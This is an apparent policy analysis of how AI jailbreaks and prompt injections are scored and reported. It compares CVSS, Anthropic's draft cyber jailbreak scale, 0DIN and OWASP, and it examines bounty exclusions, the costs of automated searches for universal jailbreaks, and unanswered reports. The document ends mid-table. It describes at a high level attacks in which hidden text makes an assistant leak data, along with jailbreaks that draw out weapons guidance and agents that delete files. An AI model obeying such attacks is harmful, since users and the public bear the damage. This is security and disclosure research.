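Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, covers harm to people in a limited way. A supplier can record that a flaw may injure someone, but this doesn't change the score. An organisation that uses the product can change the score to reflect the danger, but only if the danger results from lost integrity or availability in another system. That suits a hacked insulin pump much better than a chat model that explains how to make a poison.

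CVSS works well when a jailbroken model can access something its user can't. If a customer jailbreaks a shop's assistant and reads everyone's orders, the score is 6.5. If an ordinary employee uses the same prompt on an agent and gains full control of the company's servers, the score is 8.8. The technique is the same in both cases, so each score applies to the product rather than the jailbreak.

### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

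Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026, just after the Fable 5 dispute. Resilient Cyber names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies drafting it with Anthropic, so the finder (Amazon) and the supplier (Anthropic) in that dispute both worked on the scale. Anthropic wants the scale to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing jailbreaks.

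The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 0: no gain, and scoring stops | 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the same technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
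| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain measures how much hacking skill a jailbreak adds, while ease of weaponisation measures how little prompting skill it takes to reproduce. A jailbreak could produce work that impresses professional hackers and still take a very patient prompter to reproduce. If much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the good parts, the capability gain is smaller because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

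The scorer adds the four numbers, and the total determines the level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials (CJS-0).

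The scorer can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness that will take a long time to mitigate, a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with other open findings, and a single very serious output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

This one-way rule gives only a little protection against a supplier that wants to play down an embarrassing report, because the supplier also chooses the scores on the four axes and can end the process by choosing 0 for capability gain.

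The scale covers only cyber misuse. Its breadth axis, for example, counts types of software vulnerability, so it can't be used to score a jailbreak about nerve agents. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, says it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four axes.

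### The same behaviour in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let strangers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the CJS level depends on the date.

Anthropic describes three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak counts as severe. In the third, the model finds it today, when every scanner can detect it. The capability gain is therefore 0, which ends the scoring at CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three cases. Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10 since 2021 because it doesn't depend on who else can find the flaw.

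A moving baseline is sensible for deciding how worried to be about a jailbreak today. But Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", a gradual escalation in which no single step looks large. Fixed baselines are more consistent, but they could hold back a careful developer while its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. The Forum did not choose between the two.

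It is also unclear whether the baseline includes other jailbroken models. Suppose one technique works on five companies' models. An attacker who knows it can already use the other four, so each company could argue that its own capability gain is 0. All five would then record the technique as informational, although it is more dangerous than one that works on a single model. A model shouldn't count as an existing tool if the attacker needs the same jailbreak to use it, and Anthropic could say so in the next draft.

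Models with downloadable weights make severity harder to score, because attackers may not need a jailbreak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests at Scale AI with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited response to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. If an open-weight model's answers are good enough, an attacker gains nothing by getting the same answers from a closed model. But a prohibited response may not describe a competent attack, so the scorer also has to compare the quality of the answers.

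A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison, just as a finder's report does. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a low level meant the output was harmless or other models were just as bad.

### Ratings from Microsoft, 0DIN and OWASP

Microsoft's triage team assigns severity by looking up the type of attack and its effect in a table, rather than calculating a score. EchoLeak is rated Critical, and SearchLeak, which needed a click, is rated Important. A prohibited answer is classed as a content issue and gets no severity rating.

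For some attacks, the rating depends on how people use the model. Tampering with a model's training is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or shows them its output, and Low if only the attacker sees the results. For other attacks, the rating depends on how secret the information is. Copying a model by querying it is Critical if the weights are confidential, Important if they are internal, and Low if they are public.

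Two people will probably agree on a rating like this more often than on a score with eight inputs. But the table puts a rude poem and a recipe for a weapon in the same unrated category, so a supplier with only this table would have to rank them some other way.

0DIN rates the jailbreak technique itself on a scale from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

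BV and BM measure how many suppliers and how many models the technique works on. RT measures how well the technique carries over to other prohibited subjects, and FD measures how completely the answers deliver the prohibited content. Each runs from 0 to 1. A technique with BV = 0.6, BM = 0.5, RT = 1 and FD = 0.8 would score 10 × (0.15 + 0.075 + 0.3 + 0.24) = 7.65.

0DIN uses automatic tests for particular subjects to measure how complete an answer is. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven of them, which cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each gives a score from 0 to 100. The tests for dangerous subjects check for signs of specific technical content, so a vague answer scores low. Detailed answers that are wrong are harder for these tests to detect.

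The formula has no term for how much harm the content could do. A technique that makes models recite a copyrighted chapter can therefore score as high as one that makes them explain a chemical weapon. The formula also favours techniques that work broadly. One that works perfectly on every subject but on only one model might have values of 0.2, 0.1, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 6.65. That score would be far too low if the model were the only one that could design a new weapon.

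OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes more account of what a model can do in a particular product. It was at version 0.8 in July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project. OWASP is starting with agents and plans to cover other problems too, such as poisoned training data.

An earlier draft, version 0.5, averaged the CVSS base score with the sum of ten properties that make an agent riskier, such as autonomy, memory and tool use, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. It then multiplied the average by a factor for the current threat. In an assistant that scored 5 for these properties, a flaw like EchoLeak would get (9.3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.15 before the threat factor, and a jailbreak with a CVSS score of 0 would get 2.5, whatever the prohibited answer was. Averaging is hard to defend because it made a critical data leak look milder when the assistant wasn't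 very autonomous.

Applied to the five cases, the other scales give roughly these results:

| Case | CVSS 3.1 | CJS | Microsoft | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text makes an assistant send data to a stranger | 9.3 for EchoLeak | Outside its scope | Critical without a click, Important with one | Poor fit |
| 2. A user gets a prohibited answer | 0 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 if the subject is hacking | Content issue, no severity | Anywhere from 0 to 10 |
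| 3. An agent deletes its user's files by mistake | No attack to score | Outside its scope | No entry | No entry |
| 4. Unprovoked dangerous advice | No attack to score | Outside its scope | No entry | No entry |
| 5. An assistant shows a link that steals a password | About 4.3 if only the displayed text changes | Outside its scope | Content issue, unless data also leaks | Poor fit |

None of the four rates an agent's mistake or a wrong dose for a child. A supplier can instead estimate how many people such flaws will hurt. If a model names a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers to questions about children's doses, and parents ask 50,000 of these questions a month, it will give about five dangerous answers a month. The supplier can compare that figure with those for other flaws that could kill someone, without a weighted formula. But it needs to know how often people ask, which an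 outside finder can't find out.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures the strength of a model's defences instead of the severity of one finding. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software that recombines them. In July 2026, it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimates how much an attacker using the software would spend to find one.

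Finding a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $24 for cyber attacks alone and $58 for one that worked in every area tested. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices exclude the cost of building the software, and they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an attacker with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the $14,000 figure measures resistance to a particular set of techniques.

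A price is easier to interpret than a sum of four ratings, and it could help a CNA decide when a safeguard is "fundamentally ineffective" under rule 4.1.6. That description seems fair if anyone with $24 and suitable software can defeat the safeguard on most requests. But the price doesn't measure what the attacker gets, and a cheap jailbreak of a weak model may produce only information already available in textbooks.

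Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, but it instead measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon if attempts were independent, but they aren't, since some techniques work repeatedly and others never do. One success is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so a supplier could do well on either measure and poorly on the other.

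### Would two scorers agree?

People can agree about what happened and still give a flaw different CVSS scores. Someone who scored EchoLeak as affecting only confidentiality, with no change of scope, would get 7.5 instead of 9.3, which would lower its rating from critical to high. The published scores for the Windows shortcut flaw also differ, though by less.

With jailbreaks, people can disagree about whether the attack worked before they even consider how severe it is. A model may agree to help and then write something useless, or refuse politely and still give most of the answer. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of judging success are inconsistent and subjective, and don't match human judgement. Its method splits a harmful question into weighted smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores.

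They tested it on 400 pairs of prompts and responses that people had labelled. When the only choices were success and failure, its labels matched theirs 98.5% of the time. They then used it to re-evaluate published attacks and found that earlier work had overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. For one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the measured success rate fell from 93% to 69%.

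That gap matters for severity because ease of weaponisation and capability gain both depend on how often the output is any good. Chu and colleagues measured agreement about success, but severity is harder to judge. Two people can agree that a model wrote a working exploit but disagree about whether it would save an expert an hour or a month. Anthropic did not publish a test of agreement between scorers alongside its draft. It could run one quite cheaply by giving twenty past reports to several outside experts and comparing their scores.

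Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing before testing starts on what counts as a violation, and scoring the request separately from the response. This would help in disputes like the one over Fable 5. The record could show that one side rated the request as routine repair work and the other rated the resulting code as an exploit.

### Adding scores that aren't quantities

The scores on the CJS axes are ordinal, meaning that 3 is worse than 2, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Adding the scores can therefore give very different flaws the same total. For example, a jailbreak with 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one with 1 on every axis, even though the first gives experts a dangerous new ability and the second is a minor problem that is a little too easy to find.

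Adding the points is defensible. Anthropic means the levels to be exponential, and if each point on an axis also multiplies the danger by the same factor, adding points is equivalent to multiplying those factors. Danger should behave roughly this way, since a technique that works on ten times as many targets could do about ten times the damage. This also explains why a 0 for breadth doesn't reduce the danger to nothing, whereas a 0 for capability gain has to stop the calculation.

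But adding the scores with equal weights works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis, and Anthropic says only that a point makes a jailbreak "several times" worse. If a point of capability gain makes it ten times worse and a point of discoverability makes it twice as bad, equal weights are wrong. Anthropic's rule on raising levels can correct the level of a jailbreak that gives experts a new ability, but nothing in the draft can lower a level that is too high because several small scores add up. When people use the rule, the errors will therefore tend towards overstating severity.

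### A score that rises when the finder publishes

A technique's discoverability score depends partly on what its finder does. The technique scores 0 if a trusted finder keeps it secret and the maximum if the finder publishes it. The score is right to rise, because publishing increases the danger, but it then combines how bad the weakness is with how the finder has behaved.

A finder who reports a jailbreak privately gets a lower score than one who posts the same jailbreak online. The supplier can then treat the private report as less urgent, which rewards public posting. The score of 0 is also unreliable, because it is based on one finder keeping the technique private, not on how hard it would be for someone else to find. If FAR.AI's software can find it for $58, keeping it secret gives little protection.

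FIRST keeps such changes out of the CVSS base score and records known attacks in a separate part of the system. Anthropic could do the same by rating the weakness and its present danger separately. The danger rating would rise when the technique is published and fall when a new classifier blocks it. To set that rating, Anthropic could estimate how hard the jailbreak is to find instead of relying on the finder's promise to keep quiet.

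### Suppliers that grade their own models

The CJS level of the Amazon finding would probably be 0, because weaker models could do the same work, and that may well be right. But Anthropic made this comparison with weaker models in its own defence in June, and in July it published a scale on which the comparison alone can decide the result.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would like an independent body such as OWASP to take it over. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* objects that developers grade reports themselves using rubrics outsiders can't see, and calls for published rubrics. Anthropic's draft publishes one for cyber jailbreaks, but doesn't give the finder anyone to appeal to.

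Software suppliers also score their own vulnerabilities, as Meta did with the React flaw, but anyone with the React code could test the flaw and check the vector. A finder who disputes a CJS level may not know how other models perform on the same task and won't know how many users have already tried the jailbreak.

CNAS recommends that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity. Government testers could compare several companies' models under the same conditions, which no single supplier is well placed to do. They also have interests of their own, as the export controls showed, so they should publish their reasons along with the severity level. If the supplier and the government disagree, both scores should stay in the record.

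### Decision trees instead of scores

CVSS has been in use for about two decades, and its record suggests that severity scores alone could be a poor guide to which behaviour flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. This is because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, and not necessarily the severe ones.

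The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build, because most of the evidence of real attacks is in model suppliers' private logs.

In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA changed how federal agencies decide which flaws to repair, through Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to Resilient Cyber, the directive replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Tech Jack Solutions (2026) says it replaced a system centred on CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Both can be right, because agencies had both kinds of deadline.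 A 2019 order set deadlines by CVSS severity, and a 2021 order added deadlines for flaws in the catalogue without withdrawing the earlier order.

SSVC replaces the sum with a series of questions. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much it could harm the organisation's work and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from monitoring the flaw to acting on it immediately. Analysts don't have to weigh secrecy against damage in points, and if two of them reach different decisions, they can see which questions they answered differently.

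The question about public well-being covers physical and psychological harm to people outside the organisation, which the CVSS base score leaves out. A jailbreak for biological weapons that scores 0 in CVSS could still be judged urgent. The wrong-dose error could too, if the supplier replaced the questions about attackers with one about how often the error occurs.

SSVC also has separate decision trees for suppliers and for the organisations that use their products. This suits jailbreaks well, because a jailbreak that is trivial for a model's supplier may be an emergency for a shop whose assistant uses that model. The supplier has to decide how soon to train a new classifier, while the shop has to decide whether to disconnect its customer database that night.

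CVSS still has uses despite these problems. It failed worst when organisations used a single score to rank thousands of repairs. Anthropic's stated aim is more modest, to give developers and governments a common way to describe a jailbreak, and a short label is enough for that. In June, people using such a label might have seen within days that Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about capability gain, though somebody would still have had to test the other models to settle the disagreement.

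## What bounty exclusions do to reporting

A supplier can only rate a flaw that somebody has reported. Most large AI suppliers don't pay for jailbreaks in their public bounty programmes, so finders may report fewer of them. Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. The available evidence comes from suppliers' rules, experience with software bounties and the accounts of a few people who tried to report a jailbreak.

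### Who pays for what

In October 2025 Google opened a bounty for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters, persistently tamper with a victim's AI environment, switch on features without authorisation or cause a persistent denial of service. Google excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues" because it doesn't think a reward programme is "the right format" for content issues.

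Two Google vice presidents, Kotsovinos and Flynn, give a more practical reason in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). Google wants people to report bad content through the feedback buttons in each product, which record the model version and context that its safety staff need to diagnose the problem. The remedy is then long-term training of the whole model. Google's earlier rules, in a March 2025 copy, also excluded harmful uses that other tools already allow, and Anthropic later made a similar argument about Fable 5.

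OpenAI pays for reports of some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers problems such as an attacker's text hijacking a user's agent. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material, which could include an agent deleting its user's files by mistake. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

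A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's bounty. The threshold saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten would still hijack about 100 agents if an attacker reached 1,000 users.

Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code. Under the May 2026 rules, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but asks people to email such findings to a separate address. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without approval and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

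xAI also directs jailbreak reports to a separate address, and it includes prompt injection in that exclusion. Its bounty requires a CVSS vector, so an ordinary jailbreak, which scores 0, would struggle to earn anything even if it were in scope. According to AI Frontiers, Meta excludes jailbreaks and content issues too. Microsoft's AI bounty rules, in a copy from December 2024, excluded prompt injections whose results only the attacker sees, along with cases where a model merely pretends to run code or leak its instructions.

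Some organisations buy jailbreaks of other companies' models. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 per jailbreak, though for some models it doesn't accept jailbreaks about illegal drugs. The next table combines the suppliers' own figures with figures from four articles: Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), Quinn's article on the safety bounty, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The source for the private programme in the second row is OpenAI (2026). OpenAI doubled that programme's reward in July.

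| Finding | Who pays | Most a finder can get |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional critical security flaw | OpenAI | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Universal jailbreak for biological risks | OpenAI, private programme | $50,000 |
| Attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product | Google | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Critical security flaw | xAI | $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data through a flagship or standard product | Google | $15,000 before bonuses |
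| Safety flaw in an agent | OpenAI | $7,500 |
| Phishing or model theft | Google | $5,000 |
| Jailbreak of another company's model | 0DIN | $1,000 |
| Jailbreak sent to a public bounty | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI | Nothing |

OpenAI pays almost seven times as much for one kind of jailbreak as for any flaw reported through its public safety bounty. It clearly thinks some jailbreaks are worth paying for, but it wants to choose their subject and who looks for them.

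### What 264 companies' policies contain

The widest survey of these rules is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Piao, Li and Woods took 264 companies from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market analyst. For each company, they looked for a standard security contact file, checked three bounty platforms, searched the web and then checked the company's own site.

Researchers found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. The policies of 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two researchers independently classified 100 passages from these policies and mostly agreed, and one of them then classified the rest.

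| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one out of seven is 14%.)

Each percentage is a share of the policies that mentioned the problem, not of all 264 companies. Three companies accepted jailbreak reports, eight refused them, and roughly 250 had no policy or didn't mention jailbreaks. If one of the eight started accepting them, the share would rise from 27% to 36%.

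Most companies have therefore said nothing about jailbreaks. Some might still accept a report, but a finder can't tell in advance which ones would. Cursor, for instance, had fixed a prompt injection flaw in its agent even though its policy didn't mention AI. The survey covers policies up to August 2025, so it predates Google's AI bounty and OpenAI's safety bounty.

Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies excluded AI problems. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem. OpenAI's argument deserves more attention than that count suggests.

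### The case for not paying

A bounty works best when each payment removes a flaw. The supplier pays once, repairs the code and can reject later reports of the same flaw as duplicates. Under its rules, Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report and pays a single reward for multiple vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

This arrangement fails for jailbreaks because the supplier often can't tell whether two prompts use the same gap. It may pay for one gap many times, or refuse to pay someone who has found a new one. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

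Paying for jailbreaks could also create an endless supply of them. FAR.AI's software found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. If xAI paid $500 for each one, anyone with similar software could make about $440 and repeat the search until xAI blocked the whole class. The same offer would attract few such reports for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI put the cost of a search above $14,000. The economic case for excluding jailbreaks from bounties is therefore strongest for the suppliers with the weakest safeguards, which also most need outside reports.

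Reading every report also takes work. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty after what Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, describes as a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. Google had complained in March about invented bugs and trivial issues (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

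Those programmes deal with ordinary code. Jailbreak reports could be worse, because almost anyone can get a model to be rude or to repeat something a search engine would find, and OpenAI gives both as examples of what it won't reward. But a jailbreak report usually contains a prompt that the supplier can run a few hundred times without anyone reading it first. Judging whether the answers are dangerous is harder to automate, so it is unclear which kind of report takes more work to check.

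These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't show that a public bounty must exclude all jailbreaks. Google (2018) formally invited researchers to report ways round its abuse, fraud and spam systems. It had already paid for some over the previous two years, though it acknowledged that they weren't strictly security vulnerabilities. Spam filters are imperfect too, and spammers can always produce new variants, so Google paid for techniques rather than individual examples. Its later rules set rewards from $100 to $13,337 according to the technique's likely impact and probability. A public bounty could likewise reward only new jailbreak techniques that work on many dangerous requests.

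Suppliers can also keep accepting reports while they work on a whole class of flaws. In May 2026 Anthropic was preparing a broad fix for bypasses of the prompt that asks users to approve Claude Code's commands. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Finders then know not to expect money for these reports, and Anthropic still gets the examples.

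### Does money bring in reports?

Software bounties provide reasonable evidence that paying for reports increases reporting. In a review of its web application bounty, Google (2012) counted more than 1,100 genuine issues reported by over 200 people, and 730 of those issues earned a reward. The vast majority of the first reporters had never filed a bug with Google before it offered money. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that also found that bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often for less than a company would spend on internal security work.

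But bounties also attract bad reports. curl is a free tool that an enormous number of programs use to transfer data. The project started its bounty in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project concluded that the rewards tempted people to invent flaws and that the resulting reports overloaded the team.

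curl stopped paying but kept accepting reports. It moved them from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, then decided within a month that this had been a mistake and moved them back, as daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. A small open-source project can evidently run an intake channel without a bounty, so a large AI company should be able to. It is less clear how many good reports curl lost along with the bad ones.

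HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* is a promotional account of an open jailbreak contest. The contest drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, or about $162 per participant. That is cheap for so much testing. But the contest also offered publicity and a clear target, and nobody ran an unpaid version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the money mattered.

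### Where the effort and the findings go

If money attracts finders, some of them should move from unpaid work to paid work. Google pays up to $15,000 for making a model leak a victim's data, but nothing for making it explain a weapon. There is fairly strong evidence that rewards attract people, but only weak evidence that exclusions draw them away from jailbreaks. Many people who break models seem to enjoy it or want the attention. They can also earn money elsewhere. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest that offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

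A finder can also publish. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead of accepting the terms of a private bounty. Both know the field well, but they give no count, and FAR.AI tests models for developers, so it has an interest in how this work is organised. Their account is moderate evidence that findings end up on social media and weak evidence that exclusions are the cause. Bounties don't prevent publication by themselves. Microsoft has paid for such reports for years, yet one researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

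AI Frontiers also cites a warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on a black market. This is plausible, but AI Frontiers gives no example of a sale. A criminal has little reason to buy a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 if searching for one costs $58. The danger is greater for the best-defended models, though their suppliers are the ones that run private bounties.

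### Legal risk for finders and suppliers

To look for a jailbreak, a finder has to send requests that the supplier's usage policy forbids. A safe harbour would help, but it may not cover research that the bounty excludes. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under its policy. It generally presumes good faith if they meet certain conditions, such as testing only to find potential vulnerabilities, and it alone decides whether they have complied.

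If a jailbreak doesn't count as a vulnerability, that promise may not cover a person who looks for one, even though the same policy invites them to email what they find. A narrow definition of "vulnerability" can therefore leave finders with less protection, even if it is sensible for assigning identifiers. The promise mentions legal action but not account suspension, which is a more likely risk for most people.

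Anthropic is not unusually careless here. In the study by Piao and colleagues, two thirds of the policies that mention AI contain some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. The evidence for a gap in the wording is strong, because anyone can read the policies, but there is much less evidence of harm. AI Frontiers doesn't name anyone whom a supplier has sued or banned for reporting a jailbreak, although a vague risk may deter cautious people. Suppliers could close the gap with one sentence extending the safe harbour to jailbreaks reported in good faith.

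Suppliers also have legal worries. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. It adds that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though OpenAI later retreated from that position.

This shows that suppliers care about liability, but not that any of them has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring reports would also be risky, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated and failed to find a complete fix. A supplier worried about records would do better to publish no reporting address. In the survey, 36% of companies published none, though probably for other reasons, such as being young and short of staff.

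### When nobody answers

At worst, a supplier that doesn't pay for a class of report may also stop reading those reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak through the safety address it provides for such reports. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. According to AI Frontiers, xAI sent only an automated response.

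xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises, "We take every report seriously." Someone at xAI may have read the message and acted on it without replying. But Barton-Cooper could not know that, and a finder who gets no answer can't correct a misunderstanding or learn when it is safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Google also has a form for unlawful content, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a submission. Both options are for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to explain a technique that works on hundreds of requests. Google is right that feedback from inside the product records useful technical details. It could keep collecting those details while adding a field for the method and giving each reporter a case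 number and a reply.

The two authors go too far when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic invites anyone to email it jailbreaks, and its policy doesn't limit the subject. However, Anthropic promises a reply within three business days for potential vulnerabilities, and that promise may not apply to emails sent to the jailbreak address.

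One unanswered email and one test of a feedback form are a small sample, but they are better evidence than there is for the liability theory because they record what happened when someone tried to report a problem. Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, that send AI problems to another channel without offering a reward. This works if someone reads the messages, but the survey didn't test whether anyone does.

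### A finder's choice in numbers

Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak and values their time at $50 an hour. Writing a report good enough for someone to reproduce the jailbreak takes ten hours, and a social media post takes two. They value credit from the supplier at $1,000 and public attention at $2,000, and losing their account or needing a lawyer would cost them $4,000. The amounts and probabilities here are invented.

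| Choice | Time | Expected benefit | Expected legal or account cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to an address that may not answer | −$500 | 30% chance of credit: $300 | 5% risk: −$200 | −$400 |
| Publish at once | −$100 | 50% chance of attention: $1,000 | 10% risk: −$400 | $500 |
| Stay silent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Report to a bounty with a 20% chance of paying $5,000 | −$500 | $1,000 from the bounty, $300 from credit | 5% risk: −$200 | $600 |
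| Report to an unpaid channel that replies, offers a safe harbour and allows later publication | −$500 | 90% chance of credit: $900; 40% chance of attention: $800 | None | $1,200 |

With only the first three choices, the researcher publishes. If they also worry about what criminals might do with the post, and count that as a further cost of $1,000, publishing drops to −$500. Reporting still costs them $400, so silence becomes the best choice. When a channel rarely answers, careful finders are therefore the first to stop reporting, while careless ones post what they find. The lost reports leave no trace, which may be partly why nobody has measured the effect.

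The last row is better than the paid bounty even though the supplier pays nothing. That result depends on the invented numbers, but it seems generally true that a reply, legal protection and permission to publish later are worth money to a finder and cost the supplier little. They won't persuade every finder. If public attention were worth $10,000 to the researcher, publishing at once would be worth $4,500 and the good unpaid channel $4,400.

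### Private bounties, open channels and a clearing house

Suppliers already use several ways to collect jailbreaks without paying for them in a public bounty, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose another.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Payment | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
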